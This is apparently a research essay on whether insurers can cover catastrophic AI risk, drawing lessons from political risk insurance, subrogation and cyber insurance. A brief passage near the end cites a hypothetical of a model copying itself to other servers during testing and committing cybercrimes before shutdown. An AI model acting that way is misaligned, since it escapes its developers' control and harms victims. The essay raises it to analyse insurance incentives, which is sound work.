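Private insurers have spread their business more widely. Hughes (2025), in *Credit and political risk insurance*, estimates that the private market has about $495 billion of exposure. He writes that insurers once concentrated on commodity trade and oil-rich countries, but a typical risk is now a bank loan to a borrower in Western Europe or the United States. This shift protects them better against a crisis in developing countries, though probably worse against a recession in rich ones.

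### Is there an AI equivalent of another country?

When OPIC had too much business in Korea, it could look for more in Romania. An AI insurer has fewer alternatives, because three providers account for more than 80% of business deployments, by Trout and colleagues' count. If the insurer limited each provider's customers to 10% of its portfolio, customers of those three could make up only 30%. The other 70% would have to come from customers of the remaining providers, who make up less than a fifth of the market.

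Suppose instead the insurer accepts the market as it is. Of its 100 policyholders, 80 rely on three providers in nearly equal numbers, and the other 20 are independent. If a provider's failure triggers a full claim from every one of its customers, the insurer needs about $270 million to cover its losses in 99.5% of years. That is nearly seven times what it would need for independent policies and almost three times what it would need for the ten countries, although the expected loss is still $10 million.

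*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* contrasts an AI model's failure with a hurricane. A hurricane starts outside the insured businesses, and its damage rises with its measurable strength. A model's failure has no obvious measure of strength, and being far from the provider doesn't protect a customer. Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* reports that the reinsurance broker expects flaws in widely used models to cause losses across industries and countries at once.

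Gallagher Re's *Anthropic's Fourth Way* (Pocock, June 2026) considers models that developers release only to chosen partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos. If independent evaluators can't test a model, insurers have little way to learn how it fails or whether its failures would hit many customers together. *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026) reports another of Pocock's concerns, that developers who try to raise their scores on the same benchmarks may make their models more alike. If so, an insurer that divided its business among several providers would be less diversified than it looked.

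The article also mentions a November 2025 outage at a major technology provider, which caused $5 billion to $15 billion in losses by industry estimates. The outage is evidence about shared technology in general more than about AI models, and the estimate doesn't show how much of the loss insurers paid. Gallagher Re makes money by arranging reinsurance, so it benefits when insurers worry about large correlated losses.

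Another reinsurance broker, Guy Carpenter, was less worried in 2025. According to Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*, Guy Carpenter's analysts concluded that AI alone did not create a single point of failure, meaning a shared technology whose breakdown could disrupt many companies. CyberCube and Cyence, which build catastrophe models for cyber insurers, agreed. They thought companies did not yet use AI widely enough, or depend on it enough for their revenue, to make it a single point of failure. They expected AI to make ordinary cyber attacks more frequent and severe. One analyst gave the example of a hacker who could once carry out ten attacks a week and can now carry out 100, which he said "could start to look like an aggregation". The conclusion may not last, because it depended on how companies used AI at the time. It also covered only cyber losses, not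 a developer's liability for a physical catastrophe.

A more durable reason to doubt that all of a provider's customers would fail together is that they run different versions of a model, use it for different jobs and operate under different laws. A change that makes a model give bad tax advice could cost accountants a lot without affecting an electricity company. A ruling in one country that a model's training is unlawful doesn't decide the question elsewhere.

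This could greatly change how much money the insurer needs. Suppose each provider's customers fall into three equal groups by use, and a defect harms only one group at a time. If each policy still has a 1% yearly chance of a claim, the insurer needs about $100 million to cover claims in 99.5% of years, the same as with the ten countries. The AI equivalent of a country would then be a group of customers such as accountants who use the same model.

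But some failures would cross these boundaries. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* gives three examples of how a provider could cause correlated claims: an update that makes a model hallucinate on one kind of prompt, a security flaw in the systems that run the model, and a regulator's order to withdraw it. The update might affect only some uses, but the security flaw or the withdrawal could affect nearly all of them. Different model versions also give little protection if they run on the same servers.

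An insurer could limit its exposure to each AI model much as political risk insurers limit their exposure to each country. It would require each customer to name the models it uses and report any change, add up the limits of all the policies that depend on each model, and stop selling policies that depend on a model when its total reached a ceiling. It would also need separate totals for each cloud provider, and perhaps for each widely used piece of software. One policy would then count towards several totals, as OPIC counted a mine under both its country and its industry.

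Insurers know which country a mine is in, but as CSIS points out, they can't see which AI models their customers run. Customers may not know either, because a software supplier can build a model into its product or switch models without telling them. An insurer could make disclosure a condition of the policy, but it would then have to either refuse some claims from customers who made honest mistakes or accept that its totals for each model were wrong.

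Limits by model are even harder to use for frontier developers, because there are so few of them. Suppose an insurer covers five developers with a $200 million limit each, so its total exposure is again $1 billion. Even if the developers' losses were independent, the insurer would need $200 million to cover its losses in 99.5% of years, five times as much as with 100 small customers. The losses may not be independent, because developers use similar methods and hardware, and some prompts that defeat one model's safeguards also defeat another's.

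### Small shares and reinsurance

Insurers can make each loss smaller by taking only part of each deal. In 2002 most political risk placements in London needed four or more underwriters, according to James, and a large one could need more than ten. Sharing deals this way lets an insurer write more policies (N in the variance formula) with a smaller limit on each (L), which helps a lot when losses are independent but doesn't change the correlation between them.

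Suppose five frontier developers each have a $1 billion policy, and 20 insurers each take 5% of every policy. If one developer causes a catastrophe, each insurer owes $50 million, which a large company can afford. If a flaw common to all five developers causes five full claims, each insurer owes $250 million, and the insurance industry owes $5 billion, the same as it would have without sharing the policies.

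Reinsurance has the same weakness, and reinsurers set their own limits. For 1973, OPIC bought reinsurance from Lloyd's and other underwriters, who agreed to pay half of its expropriation claims, up to $14 million per country. Where OPIC insured $28 million or less, the reinsurers covered the full half. In a country with $56 million of cover, they would pay only a quarter of each claim, and in the Dominican Republic, by the same formula, only about 7%. The reinsurers therefore covered the smallest share of claims in the countries where OPIC was most exposed.

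An AI insurer would probably face the same kind of limit. A reinsurer normally spreads its risk by covering insurers in different places, since a flood in Germany doesn't cause one in Japan. But if it reinsures AI policies in both countries, many of the customers will depend on the same few models. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* suggests that reinsurers could either cap their losses from a model's failure, as they do for a named storm, or exclude it and make insurers buy separate cover. The paper predicts that these explicit caps and exclusions will appear before larger schemes that need a more developed market. Either one would give the electricity company less cover for the event that could hurt it most.

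### Limits on single risks and fixed terms

Political risk insurers also limit how long they are exposed. Private policy terms had grown from three years to as many as 15 by 1998. After the attacks of 2001 and the crisis in Argentina, Lloyd's cut its maximum terms from ten years to seven, seven to five and five to three. Shorter terms matter because, as OPIC's experience shows, a lower limit for a country affects only new policies until the old ones expire.

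AI insurers can easily use both tools. The specialist policies already have low limits, and a one-year term lets the insurer change the wording or decline to renew before the next generation of models arrives. Munich Re's aiSure sets a separate limit for each guarantee, bases the price on how much the customer uses the system, and uses regular reports that should show the insurer when several systems begin to underperform at once.

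But neither tool helps much if a shared model suddenly fails. A thousand policies of $25 million each could still cost $25 billion in a single week. A short policy term may not end a liability insurer's exposure either, because victims can sue years after the harm. The insurer can limit cover to claims made during the policy year, but this leaves the customer to find cover for later ones.

An insurer could also reserve the right to suspend cover for a model at short notice, as war-risk insurers did after Russia invaded Ukraine. If researchers found a dangerous defect, the insurer could give customers a few days to switch models before their cover ended. This would limit further losses, but the insurer would probably still owe money for harm that had already begun. A hospital or power network might also be unable to switch in a few days, and would lose its cover when it most needed it.

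### Losses in other lines and investments

Insurers often sell political risk cover alongside unrelated types of insurance. A coup in Africa doesn't cause a hurricane in Florida, so an insurer can use the same capital to back cover for both.

The attacks of September 2001 showed how losses in other lines of insurance can reduce the supply of political risk cover. The attacks didn't directly cause a single political risk claim, as John Salinger of AIG wrote in Moran's volume, but they caused simultaneous losses in property, life, workers' compensation and several other lines. Many Lloyd's syndicates had bought one reinsurance contract to protect all their lines, including political risk, and could pay to renew it two or three times if they used it up. They used up the cover and all the renewals within a day. Many then stopped selling new policies, which reduced the cover available for a single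 political risk project by about $300 million.

Insurers also lost money on their investments. After the attacks, many had to sell shares to raise cash when prices were already falling, so they received less than they had expected.

An AI catastrophe would be more likely than a coup to directly cause claims in an insurer's other lines of business. After the regional blackout, the same insurer might owe money under the electricity company's AI policy, a factory's property policy, a hospital's liability policy and policies that protect company directors from lawsuits. Some of those policies might not mention AI. An engineered pandemic would add life and health claims. An insurer that had limited its AI policies to $100 million per model could owe several times that amount, unless it counted its silent AI exposure under the same limit.

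An insurer's investments could lose value in the same week that the claims arrive. If a government withdrew a widely used model after a disaster, shares in the developer, its cloud provider and companies that relied on the model would probably fall. How much this would hurt each insurer depends on what it owns. Insurers also increasingly use AI to assess risks and handle claims, as Bolivar reports, so an insurer that relied on the withdrawn model might struggle to process claims just as thousands arrived.

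An insurer can limit its losses from a single event without waiting for better data on AI catastrophes. For each major model, it can add up what it could lose on its AI policies, on other policies that might pay, and on its shares and bonds in companies that depend on that model, then set one limit for the total.

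## Who repays the insurer after it has paid a claim?

Exposure limits reduce what an insurer pays after a bad event. Political risk insurers also expect to recover much of what they pay, usually from the government that caused the loss. An insurer of frontier AI developers would seldom have a comparable party to recover from.

### How an insurer takes over a claim

Suppose the phosphate mine's owner bought its policy from OPIC, and the new president has seized the mine. Karagöz's Frankfurt doctoral thesis, *The Law of Foreign Investment Insurance*, describes what OPIC's standard contract required next.

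The owner applied for compensation and had to justify the amount it claimed. In the meantime it had to protect its own rights against the host government, for example by negotiating in good faith and using the local courts. If it gave those rights up, OPIC owed it nothing, because OPIC would have had no rights to take over. OPIC decided the claim without involving the host government and told the owner how much it would pay. When OPIC paid, the owner transferred its shares in the mine and its legal claims to the agency. OPIC could decline part of what the owner offered and, if the owner still controlled a usable warehouse, deduct its book value from the payment.

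OPIC then asked the host government to repay it. That government had already accepted OPIC's right to claim when it signed the agreement with the United States that let the agency operate there. OPIC could claim no more than the investor could have, though the US government could also make its own claim under international law. Under the 1997 agreement with India, the two governments had to negotiate for six months before either could go to arbitration. If OPIC collected more than it had paid the investor, plus costs and interest, it owed the investor the difference.

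The dispute over the Dabhol power plant in India went through most of these steps. The state electricity board stopped paying for the plant's power, and Indian courts barred the project company from taking the dispute to international arbitration. Two of the plant's American owners, Bechtel and General Electric, claimed on their OPIC policies in December 2001. OPIC had not decided by the following October, so they took it to arbitration, and in September 2003 they won $28.57 million each. OPIC also paid a claim from Bank of America, which had lent to the project.

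The next month the American embassy asked India to negotiate repayment. The United States filed for arbitration in November 2004, the first time it had done so under one of these agreements, and the two sides settled by the summer of 2005. A company owned by the Indian government bought out the two investors and the foreign lenders, and OPIC recovered its losses.

Recovery took much longer in Vietnam. After the communist victory in 1975, OPIC paid five expropriation claims to American investors, and Vietnam reimbursed it in full in 1995, according to OPIC (1998). That year Vietnam also agreed to pay a lump sum for the claims of other Americans. A US commission had already awarded 192 of them about $99.5 million in principal, according to the Justice Department's *Completed Programs Vietnam*. Vietnam was then trying to restore normal economic relations with the United States, and OPIC needed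 a new agreement to insure new projects there. Talks began in November 1995, and the agreement OPIC signed in 1998 again recognised its right to take over investors' claims, according to an OPIC fact sheet.

### What the recovery rates leave out

OPIC and DFC recovered about 96% of the claims they paid between 1971 and 2024, or $1.02 billion of $1.06 billion, according to the Center for Global Development. Private insurers get back much less. On the policies that BPL Global placed from 1983 to 2005, recoveries cut the loss ratio from about 85% to 44%, so insurers recovered roughly 48% of what they paid. BPL Global thinks that without recoveries, claims plus expenses would probably have exceeded premiums.

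Other public insurers have not matched OPIC's recovery rate either. According to MIGA figures quoted by Karagöz, Berne Union members paid $795 million in investment claims between 1996 and 2008 and recovered around 45% of it. Public insurers paid most of that $795 million, so OPIC's higher rate probably owes much to the US government's influence.

The overall recovery rate also depends heavily on the CalEnergy claim, which Karagöz puts at $217 million, slightly less than Hansen does. Indonesia agreed in late 2001 to reimburse OPIC. If it had refused, the rate would be about 75%.

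The agencies have so far recovered a smaller share of recent claims. Up to the 2015 financial year, OPIC had paid $977.2 million on 298 claims and recovered $1.006 billion, or 103%, according to TXF's *OPIC* (2016), an article by one of the agency's vice presidents. The rate probably exceeds 100% because recoveries include interest. If the 2015 and 2024 totals are comparable, the agencies paid about $83 million on 13 more claims in between and recovered about $14 million more, roughly a sixth of what they paid. That share may rise, because recoveries can arrive years after the payment.

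Delay reduces the value of a recovery. At the 10% cost of capital used earlier, $100 repaid after two years, about as long as India took, is worth $83 on the day the insurer pays the claim. After twenty years it is worth $15. If Vietnam repaid the original sums without interest, OPIC's full recovery was worth less than a sixth of what it had paid out. US consumer prices nearly tripled in the meantime.

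OPIC's recovery rate also omits the diplomatic effort. In 2001, Secretary of State Colin Powell raised Dabhol with India's foreign minister, the National Security Council set up a working group on it, and OPIC's president wrote to the Indian prime minister. This took officials' time and may have displaced other requests that Washington could have made of India. Taxpayers in the host country fund the recoveries. Karagöz objects that this can make them pay for projects that were weak from the start, and argues that Dabhol's failure was foreseeable.

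Private insurers have no agreements like OPIC's with host governments. But according to Gupta's Oxford thesis, *The Relationship between Political Risk Insurance Policies and International Investment Agreements*, most investment treaties let an insurer "step into the shoes" of the investor. An insurer that pays a bank for a defaulted loan can also take over the loan and sell it to another investor, usually at a discount. Such sales played an important part in the $23.7 million of recoveries that the broker WTW reported for 2024 in its *Global Financial Solutions Claims Review 2024* (2025). Governments accounted for 52% of that sum.

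### Do governments hesitate to harm insured projects?

A government that expects to repay the insurer in full gains little by seizing a mine, so subrogation should discourage seizures. Public insurers also try to settle disputes before anyone files a claim. MIGA's *What We Do* describes the agency's World Bank Group membership as a source of leverage and promises that the agency will intervene at the first sign of trouble. MIGA paid only 11 claims in its first 35 years and resolved 155 potential claims before investors filed them, according to *MIGA*, a Center for Global Development paper (Mathiasen and Aboneaaj, 2023).

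They attribute part of this record to a "halo effect". The World Bank has no firm policy of withholding loans from a government that mistreats a MIGA client, but its country director can call the finance minister, whose government may need another loan. Private insurers sometimes benefit from similar influence. Karagöz recounts that during Argentina's crisis in 2002, the central bank exempted certain investors from currency controls because members of the Berne Union insured them.

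Gamso and Nelson (2019), in *Does partnering with the World Bank shield investors from political risks*, tested a similar idea using data on countries over time and interviews with senior managers. They found that support from the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank Group's arm for private investment, helped reduce aggressive acts by host governments. This supports the halo effect, but the corporation finances projects and does not insure them. Country-level data also can't show that the corporation's support made a particular project safer.

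MIGA may also have had few claims because of the projects it chose. It needs projects that its reinsurers consider fairly safe, and more than half of its exposure has often been in high- and upper-middle-income countries. *Rewarding a friend*, a 2024 study of MIGA, proposes that its staff informally favour countries aligned with the United States. If so, many of those governments would have been unlikely to seize an American mine anyway. The figure of 155 disputes comes from MIGA, and nobody can know how many would have ended in claims.

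Insurance might also encourage governments to behave badly. If investors keep coming because they are insured, a government has less reason to make its courts fairer or its officials more accountable. This worry is stronger for private insurers, because a government that repays only half of what it took keeps the other half.

The opposite danger is that pressure from an insurer stops a government from doing something reasonable. Karagöz cites a report that a MIGA official told a developing country its new environmental rules would be "tantamount to expropriation".

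An insurer can also be more willing to pay a doubtful claim when it has a good chance of recovering the money. After guerrillas cut power lines in Colombia in 2001, the regulator capped electricity prices, and two investors in power plants claimed that the cap was expropriation. OPIC was initially inclined to deny both claims because commercial problems might explain the losses, but it paid them to avoid the uncertainty of arbitration. Karagöz argues that the prospect of being repaid makes such decisions easier. An AI insurer with nobody to pursue for repayment would have more reason to fight a doubtful claim.

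### Whom could an AI insurer pursue?

A political risk insurer that pays a claim usually receives something in return, such as shares in a mine, an unpaid loan or local currency. A liability insurer that compensates the owner of a cold store for spoiled food receives nothing it can sell. It can recover money only from someone else who was legally responsible for the loss.

Suppose the electricity company's agent starts a blackout and its insurer pays $50 million to the victims. The insurer could seek repayment from the developer that supplied the model, but it takes over only the rights the electricity company had, and the contract limits those. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. They also rule out damages for lost profits and lost production, and the limits apply even to negligence and product liability.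 If the electricity company had paid Anthropic $2 million in fees over that period, its insurer could recover at most $2 million, or 4% of its payment.

Anthropic's promise to defend customers and pay judgments against them is exempt from the cap, but it covers only intellectual property claims. An undated version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* contains a similar cap and promise, though it lifts the cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, confirm that the promise to customers who build on its models covers claims that a model's output infringes someone's rights. These promises would help a publisher accused of copying, but not an electricity company after a blackout.

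The contract could increase what the electricity company's insurer pays. Under those OpenAI business terms, customers must reimburse OpenAI for other people's claims related to the applications they build with its models. If the owner of the cold store sued OpenAI directly, OpenAI could seek reimbursement from the electricity company, whose insurer might have to pay it. Anthropic's reimbursement clause is narrower. It covers claims about data the customer supplies and claims about uses that break Anthropic's rules.

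Large customers may be able to negotiate better terms, and courts often refuse to enforce caps on liability when the wrongdoing was deliberate. Victims who never signed the contract can still sue the developer, but if they won, the developer's insurer would pay. It would also pay if the electricity company's insurer somehow recovered its $50 million from the developer. The money would then move from one insurer to another, or stay where it was if the same company insured both, whereas Indonesia's repayment came from outside the insurance industry.

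If a criminal group had used the model to attack the network, the insurer could sue the criminals. If the group had signed up as a business, Anthropic's insurer could also take over Anthropic's right to recover the money under its contract, because business customers agree to cover claims that arise when they break the usage policy. But the insurer would have to identify the group, find its members and win a judgment in a country that would enforce it. Even if the police seized $20 million from a group that had done $2 billion of damage, the victims and insurers would together recover only 1% of the loss.

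A hostile state has more money but less reason to pay. The Center for Global Development thought subrogation would be impossible to enforce under the US government's 2026 plan to reinsure ships near Iran. Sanctions can complicate matters further, since insurers often need an American or British licence to pay a claim with a Russian connection, according to Simpson. A former enemy may eventually repay, as Vietnam did, but Vietnam had taken over property in its own territory, whereas a state that attacks through software can deny involvement.

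That leaves the insured company, but an insurer normally can't recover from its own customer a loss that the customer paid it to cover. The insurer can refuse to pay if the customer lied on its application or caused the harm on purpose. With a surety bond, by contrast, the issuer pays the victims and then bills its customer. A frontier developer could buy such a bond, which would get money to victims quickly. But the developer would still bear the loss, and if the catastrophe bankrupted it, the issuer would recover little or nothing.

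### The price without recoveries

In the pricing formula, r is the share of a payment that the insurer recovers. The table again uses a $100 million limit, $20 million of capital, a 10% cost of capital and no expenses.

| Share recovered (r) | Price if the yearly chance of a claim is 1% | Price if it is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | $2.04m | $2.4m |
| 50% | $2.5m | $7m |
| Nothing | $3m | $12m |

If the insurer has correctly estimated the chance of a claim at 1%, losing all its recoveries raises the price by less than half. For an AI insurer that holds capital equal to the full limit, the price would rise only from $10.04 million to $11 million. Having no one to recover from therefore doesn't by itself make AI cover unaffordable.

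Recoveries matter much more when the insurer's estimate is wrong. Suppose two insurers both assume a 1% chance of a claim and the true chance is 10%. The one that recovers 96% of what it pays charges $2.04 million when it should charge $2.4 million, a shortfall of $0.36 million a year. The one that recovers nothing charges $3 million and falls short by $9 million a year, 25 times as much.

OPIC's record is weak evidence that underwriters can price rare disasters by judgement. The Center for Global Development puts the programme's profits since 1971 at nearly $1 billion, close to the $1.02 billion the programme recovered after paying claims. Without those recoveries, half a century of premiums would roughly have covered claims and costs, leaving almost nothing to compensate investors for their capital.

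### Political violence as the closer comparison

Political risk insurers can't always recover what they pay out either. MIGA had paid nine claims when Karagöz was writing. It recovered its payments on the two expropriation claims from the host governments. It recovered nothing on the other seven, which concerned war, terrorism and civil disturbance, according to one of its lawyers.

OPIC had many small claims of this kind. From 2014 to 2016 it agreed to pay the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, more than $874,000 for supplies, vehicles and office equipment looted or destroyed in Yemen, South Sudan and the Central African Republic. An insurer that takes over such a claim has a right to recover the money from a militia that will never pay. It can ask the government for the money only if the government was legally responsible for the loss.

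An AI insurer would be in much the same position after an attack by criminals or a hostile state. Early diplomacy would not help it much, because a blackout can spread in minutes and criminals don't care who insures their victims. A dispute over a mine, by contrast, can last for months before the waiting period ends, which gives the World Bank's country director time to call the minister.

Political violence is therefore the better guide to what an AI insurer could recover, and the private market's record there is less encouraging. According to the Center for Global Development, most private insurers left Ukraine after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and DFC and MIGA became the insurers of last resort. The main reason was probably the growing chance of a claim, but the poor prospect of recovering anything from Russia probably contributed. Private cover for attacks that use AI could disappear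 in the same way after the first large attack.

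## Does insurance make the insured more careful or more careless?

An insurer that can't recover its payments from anyone has more reason to prevent losses, and its customer is often in the best position to prevent them. But the customer has less reason to take care when someone else will pay for the loss. Economists call this moral hazard.

### Moral hazard and adverse selection

Suppose the phosphate mine's owner could run a clinic for the surrounding villages for $1 million a year, and the goodwill would cut the yearly chance of losing the $100 million mine from 3% to 1%. (These figures are invented.) Without insurance, the clinic saves the owner an expected $2 million a year, so it is worth running. With the $90 million policy, the owner has only $10 million at stake, so the clinic saves an expected $200,000 a year and is no longer worth running.

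The insurers lose the most from this, because the clinic would have saved them $1.8 million a year in expected claims. They could offer to cut the premium by $900,000 if the owner runs the clinic, and both sides would come out ahead. But the insurers would have to know that clinics lower the risk and check that this one stays open. Much of the dispute about AI insurance is over whether insurers could tell which AI safety measures lower risk and check that companies keep them in place.

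Adverse selection happens before the sale, when customers know more about their own risk than the insurer does. Suppose half the mine owners who ask for a $90 million policy face a 1% yearly chance of a claim, half face 3%, and the insurers can't tell them apart. Leaving aside capital and expenses, the insurers charge everyone the average expected claim, $1.8 million. Owners who know they are in the safer half would be paying twice their own expected claim, so many go without insurance. If they all do, the insurers collect $1.8 million from each remaining customer and expect to pay out $2.7 million.

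### What a political risk policy asks of the investor

Political risk insurers deal with both problems mainly through the contract. The owner's 10% retention gives it only a weak reason to protect the mine. In the clinic example, without a discount, the clinic would pay for itself only if the owner kept at least half the loss. OPIC came close to that with its largest or most sensitive projects, cutting its share to 50% by the seventh year. The waiting period also helps, because an owner that can't collect for months has a reason to keep negotiating.

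Insurers also try not to pay for losses the owner caused. One of the OECD's conditions for an insurable risk is that the event must be "independent of the will of the insured". An owner that loses its licence for ignoring its terms has a poor claim.

The duty to disclose addresses adverse selection. According to Clifford Chance, the owner may have to tell the insurers about any particular worry that made it want a policy, such as a recent threat from a minister. The owner might also lose its cover if it breaks local law. Once trouble starts, it must usually limit its loss, and it may need the insurers' consent before it discusses a settlement. Insurers sometimes help resolve the dispute. Ikawa, in Moran's volume, describes how MIGA mediated between a power company and the government of Jiangsu province in China before their dispute became a claim.

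Private insurers commonly require the owner to keep the policy secret, because a government that knew the owner would be compensated might feel freer to take the mine. Public insurers make their involvement known so that they can influence the government. An AI company would usually rather advertise its insurance, since proof of cover reassures nervous customers. But plaintiffs' lawyers then learn roughly how much they can get in a settlement.

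The insurer's last resort is to cancel. OPIC did this in 1995 to one of the largest mining companies it insured.

### OPIC and the Grasberg mine

Grasberg, in the Indonesian half of New Guinea, held the world's largest known gold deposit. In 1990, OPIC insured its American operator, Freeport-McMoRan, for $100 million under a policy meant to last 20 years (Chatterjee 1995, *U.S. agency cancels insurance for Indonesia mining project*). MIGA added a $50 million guarantee against breach of contract and war for a $500 million expansion (MIGA, *Freeport Indonesia, Incorporated*).

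The mine then grew quickly, from milling 72,500 tonnes of ore a day in 1994 to 126,800 a day in the last quarter of 1995, according to Freeport-McMoRan Copper & Gold's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to the US securities regulator. Nearly all of that ore became tailings, the crushed waste left after the metal is removed, and the company discharged them into a river.

In 1994 OPIC hired a consultancy, EnviroSearch International, to review the environmental effects of Freeport's mine, according to The Austin Chronicle's *The Report on the Mine* (2005). OPIC cancelled the policy at the end of October 1995. It told Freeport that production had doubled from the agreed level and that tailings had degraded a large area of lowland rainforest, Down To Earth reported. US law required OPIC to refuse projects that posed major or unreasonable environmental hazards. In footnotes to its letter, which The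 Austin Chronicle published, OPIC added that tailings seemed to have reached a second river, although Freeport's 1990 study had indicated that they wouldn't. OPIC's monitoring also pointed to acid drainage and toxic metals.

OPIC had never before cancelled a policy on environmental or human rights grounds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Citing Pollution Overseas, U.S. Cuts Firm's Insurance*. Indonesia's president, Suharto, had asked President Clinton in person to keep the cover in place. The New York Times reported that Freeport's directors, including former Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, had lobbied too. Church and aid groups had accused Indonesian soldiers of killing and torturing people around the mine, and unnamed US officials later said that the killings were an unstated reason for the cancellation. Freeport denied any part in the abuses.

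Freeport said OPIC had neither a factual nor a legal basis for cancelling, and took the dispute to arbitration. It also told its shareholders that the insurance was not financially material. That was probably true, since Freeport had put more than $2 billion into the mine and OPIC's policy covered at most about 5% of that.

The two sides settled in April 1996. OPIC restored the cover until the end of the year, and Freeport promised to build up a trust fund for environmental reclamation that would reach $100 million by the time mining ended. Freeport would manage the fund itself. OPIC justified the deal by citing a new audit that described the waste as "non-toxic, only unsightly". *Indonesia Gold Mine Gets US Political Risk Insurance* (Chatterjee, 1996) contrasted this description with aerial photographs of thousands of hectares of dead forest along the river.

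That September, Freeport dropped all its political risk insurance. MIGA had been preparing to send a three-member team to investigate the mine but had not yet set a date (Chatterjee 1996, *Mining Company Cancels Risk Insurance*). Freeport said it dropped the insurance because Indonesia was stable. Freeport-McMoRan Copper & Gold reported that by the end of the year it was building the capacity to mill 160,000 tonnes a day and planning for at least 190,000.

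OPIC had the powers that people hope AI insurers will have. It could send in experts, compare what they found with what the customer had promised, and withdraw the cover. OPIC used these powers to get a promise of $100 million from Freeport, which is more than most insurers have ever got from a polluter whose damage they did not have to cover. But it had them only as long as Freeport was willing to be insured, and using them did not slow the mine's growth. OPIC would have had much more influence over a smaller company whose bank refused to lend without insurance.

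Outsiders also could not judge who was right. *Chronicle Sues OPIC* (Duff, 1996) reported that the agency had released more than 3,500 pages, mostly newspaper stories, and blacked out much of the key documents. The consultancy's report became public only after The Austin Chronicle won a lawsuit in 1999.

Finally, OPIC acted because a law required it to. The policy did not cover the forest, so a private political risk insurer would have had a financial reason to object to the pollution only if it made a claim more likely, for example by provoking riots. An insurer that had sold Freeport liability cover would have had to pay for the damage to the forest.

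### Whose choices cause the loss

A foreign government usually causes the losses that political risk insurance covers. A mine owner can choose a more stable country, hire guards and treat its neighbours well, but it can't prevent a coup. A frontier AI developer, by contrast, makes many of the decisions that determine whether its model causes a catastrophe, including how capable to make the model, how long to test it, which safeguards to add, who may use it and when to release it.

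Moral hazard weakens insurance when the insurer can't see the decisions that affect risk. A developer could cut a month of testing to beat a rival, and its insurer might not find out until the developer files a claim. Such a loss also isn't quite "independent of the will of the insured", because the developer chooses how much risk to run, even though it doesn't want a catastrophe.

An insurer that can see the insured's decisions gains more from influencing them when those decisions have a larger effect on the risk. Take a $1 billion policy with a 1% yearly chance of a full claim. If a mine owner's best efforts could lower that chance to 0.9%, perfect supervision would save the insurers $1 million a year in expected claims. If an AI developer's best efforts could lower it to 0.2%, supervision would save $8 million, enough to pay for a small team of engineers. But a careless developer might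 raise the chance to 3%, which would add $20 million a year in expected claims. An insurer that cannot see inside the company should therefore refuse to sell the policy or keep the limit very low.

The other AI losses lie somewhere in between. The electricity company can't repair a defective model, but it can keep a manual override and train people to use it. A developer doesn't control whether criminals try to misuse its model, but it does decide who gets access and what the model refuses to do. Those decisions are like a mine owner's spending on guards, but they probably make a bigger difference.

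### What happened in cyber insurance

Cyber insurance has already given insurers a chance to make a digital technology safer. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which precautions stopped attacks, give discounts to companies that took them, and update their requirements every year, much faster than a regulator could.

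Schwarcz, a professor of insurance law, and Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that cyber insurers helped companies pay for attacks and avoid liability but did little to make their networks safer. They expect the same with AI.

Their first piece of evidence is that cyber insurers seldom found out which safeguards worked. Apart from breaches of personal data, companies did not have to report most incidents, and many kept quiet for fear of lawsuits. Insurers' own claims files were not much more informative. In a companion article, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) explain that the lawyers whom insurers supply after an attack sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, because plaintiffs could use the record in court. Many insurers require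 encryption, firewalls and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), but often lack good evidence about which helps most.

Cyber insurers also didn't price for security. They mostly sent customers a long questionnaire instead of testing their networks. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication while some old accounts still lacked it. Brokers and customers wanted a quick process, so an insurer that asked for more risked losing the business. Most insurers therefore based premiums on revenue and industry, and a company that spent heavily on security paid about as much as a similar one that didn't.

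Then in 2019 and 2020 ransomware claims surged. Insurers hadn't predicted it, and they doubled or tripled premiums for many customers.

Schwarcz and Wolff think AI is harder still. Companies have little reason to publicise AI failures, experts agree less about which safeguards work, and few insurers employ people who could examine a model. They cite a 2025 IBM study in which 13% of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those had no access controls on their AI systems. They take this as evidence that companies protect AI poorly. It also suggests that an insurer could start by asking for access controls, although the figure would be more useful if we knew what share of unbreached companies also lacked them.

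Schwarcz and Wolff make exceptions for crashes by self-driving cars, which are visible and fairly frequent, so insurers could probably learn to price them, and for narrow guarantees of an AI system's performance, which already work. For other AI risks, they want governments to require tests, audits and incident reports before harm occurs. Congress did not pass a law requiring companies to report cyber incidents until 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting, and Schwarcz and Wolff blame the delay on the hope that insurers would collect the data.

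The conduct of AI insurers so far gives some support to doubts that insurance makes the insured more careful. CSIS describes insurance as the most important unofficial regulator of AI use in the United States, but says it regulates by withdrawing cover and sets few standards.

### Trout's reply

Trout's 2025 article on regulation by insurance starts from the same worry. Insurance always adds some moral hazard. It reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh that hazard, which is possible only if companies were taking too little care before they were insured. If every company bore the full cost of its mistakes, insurance could only make matters worse.

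Trout then asks where companies take too little care, and sorts accidents by who suffers and how much. If a power tool injures its buyers, customers hear about it and buy another brand, so the maker has a reason to improve the tool whether or not it has insurance, and an insurer can add little. People who live near a nuclear plant aren't its customers and can't punish it that way. If the accident is also rare and very large, managers tend to underestimate it, and the company may go bankrupt before it has paid for the damage. Insurers can do the most good in these cases. Trout's AI example is a model that copies itself to other servers while the developer is still testing it, then commits major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The framework doesn't cover deliberate attacks, so it fits the blackout scenario better than the one in which criminals shut down hospitals.

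Trout thinks frontier developers have several reasons to take too little care. They are racing for a huge market. A developer that does safety research pays the whole cost, while its rivals get much of the benefit. One company's disaster would damage the reputation of all of them. The company most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger.

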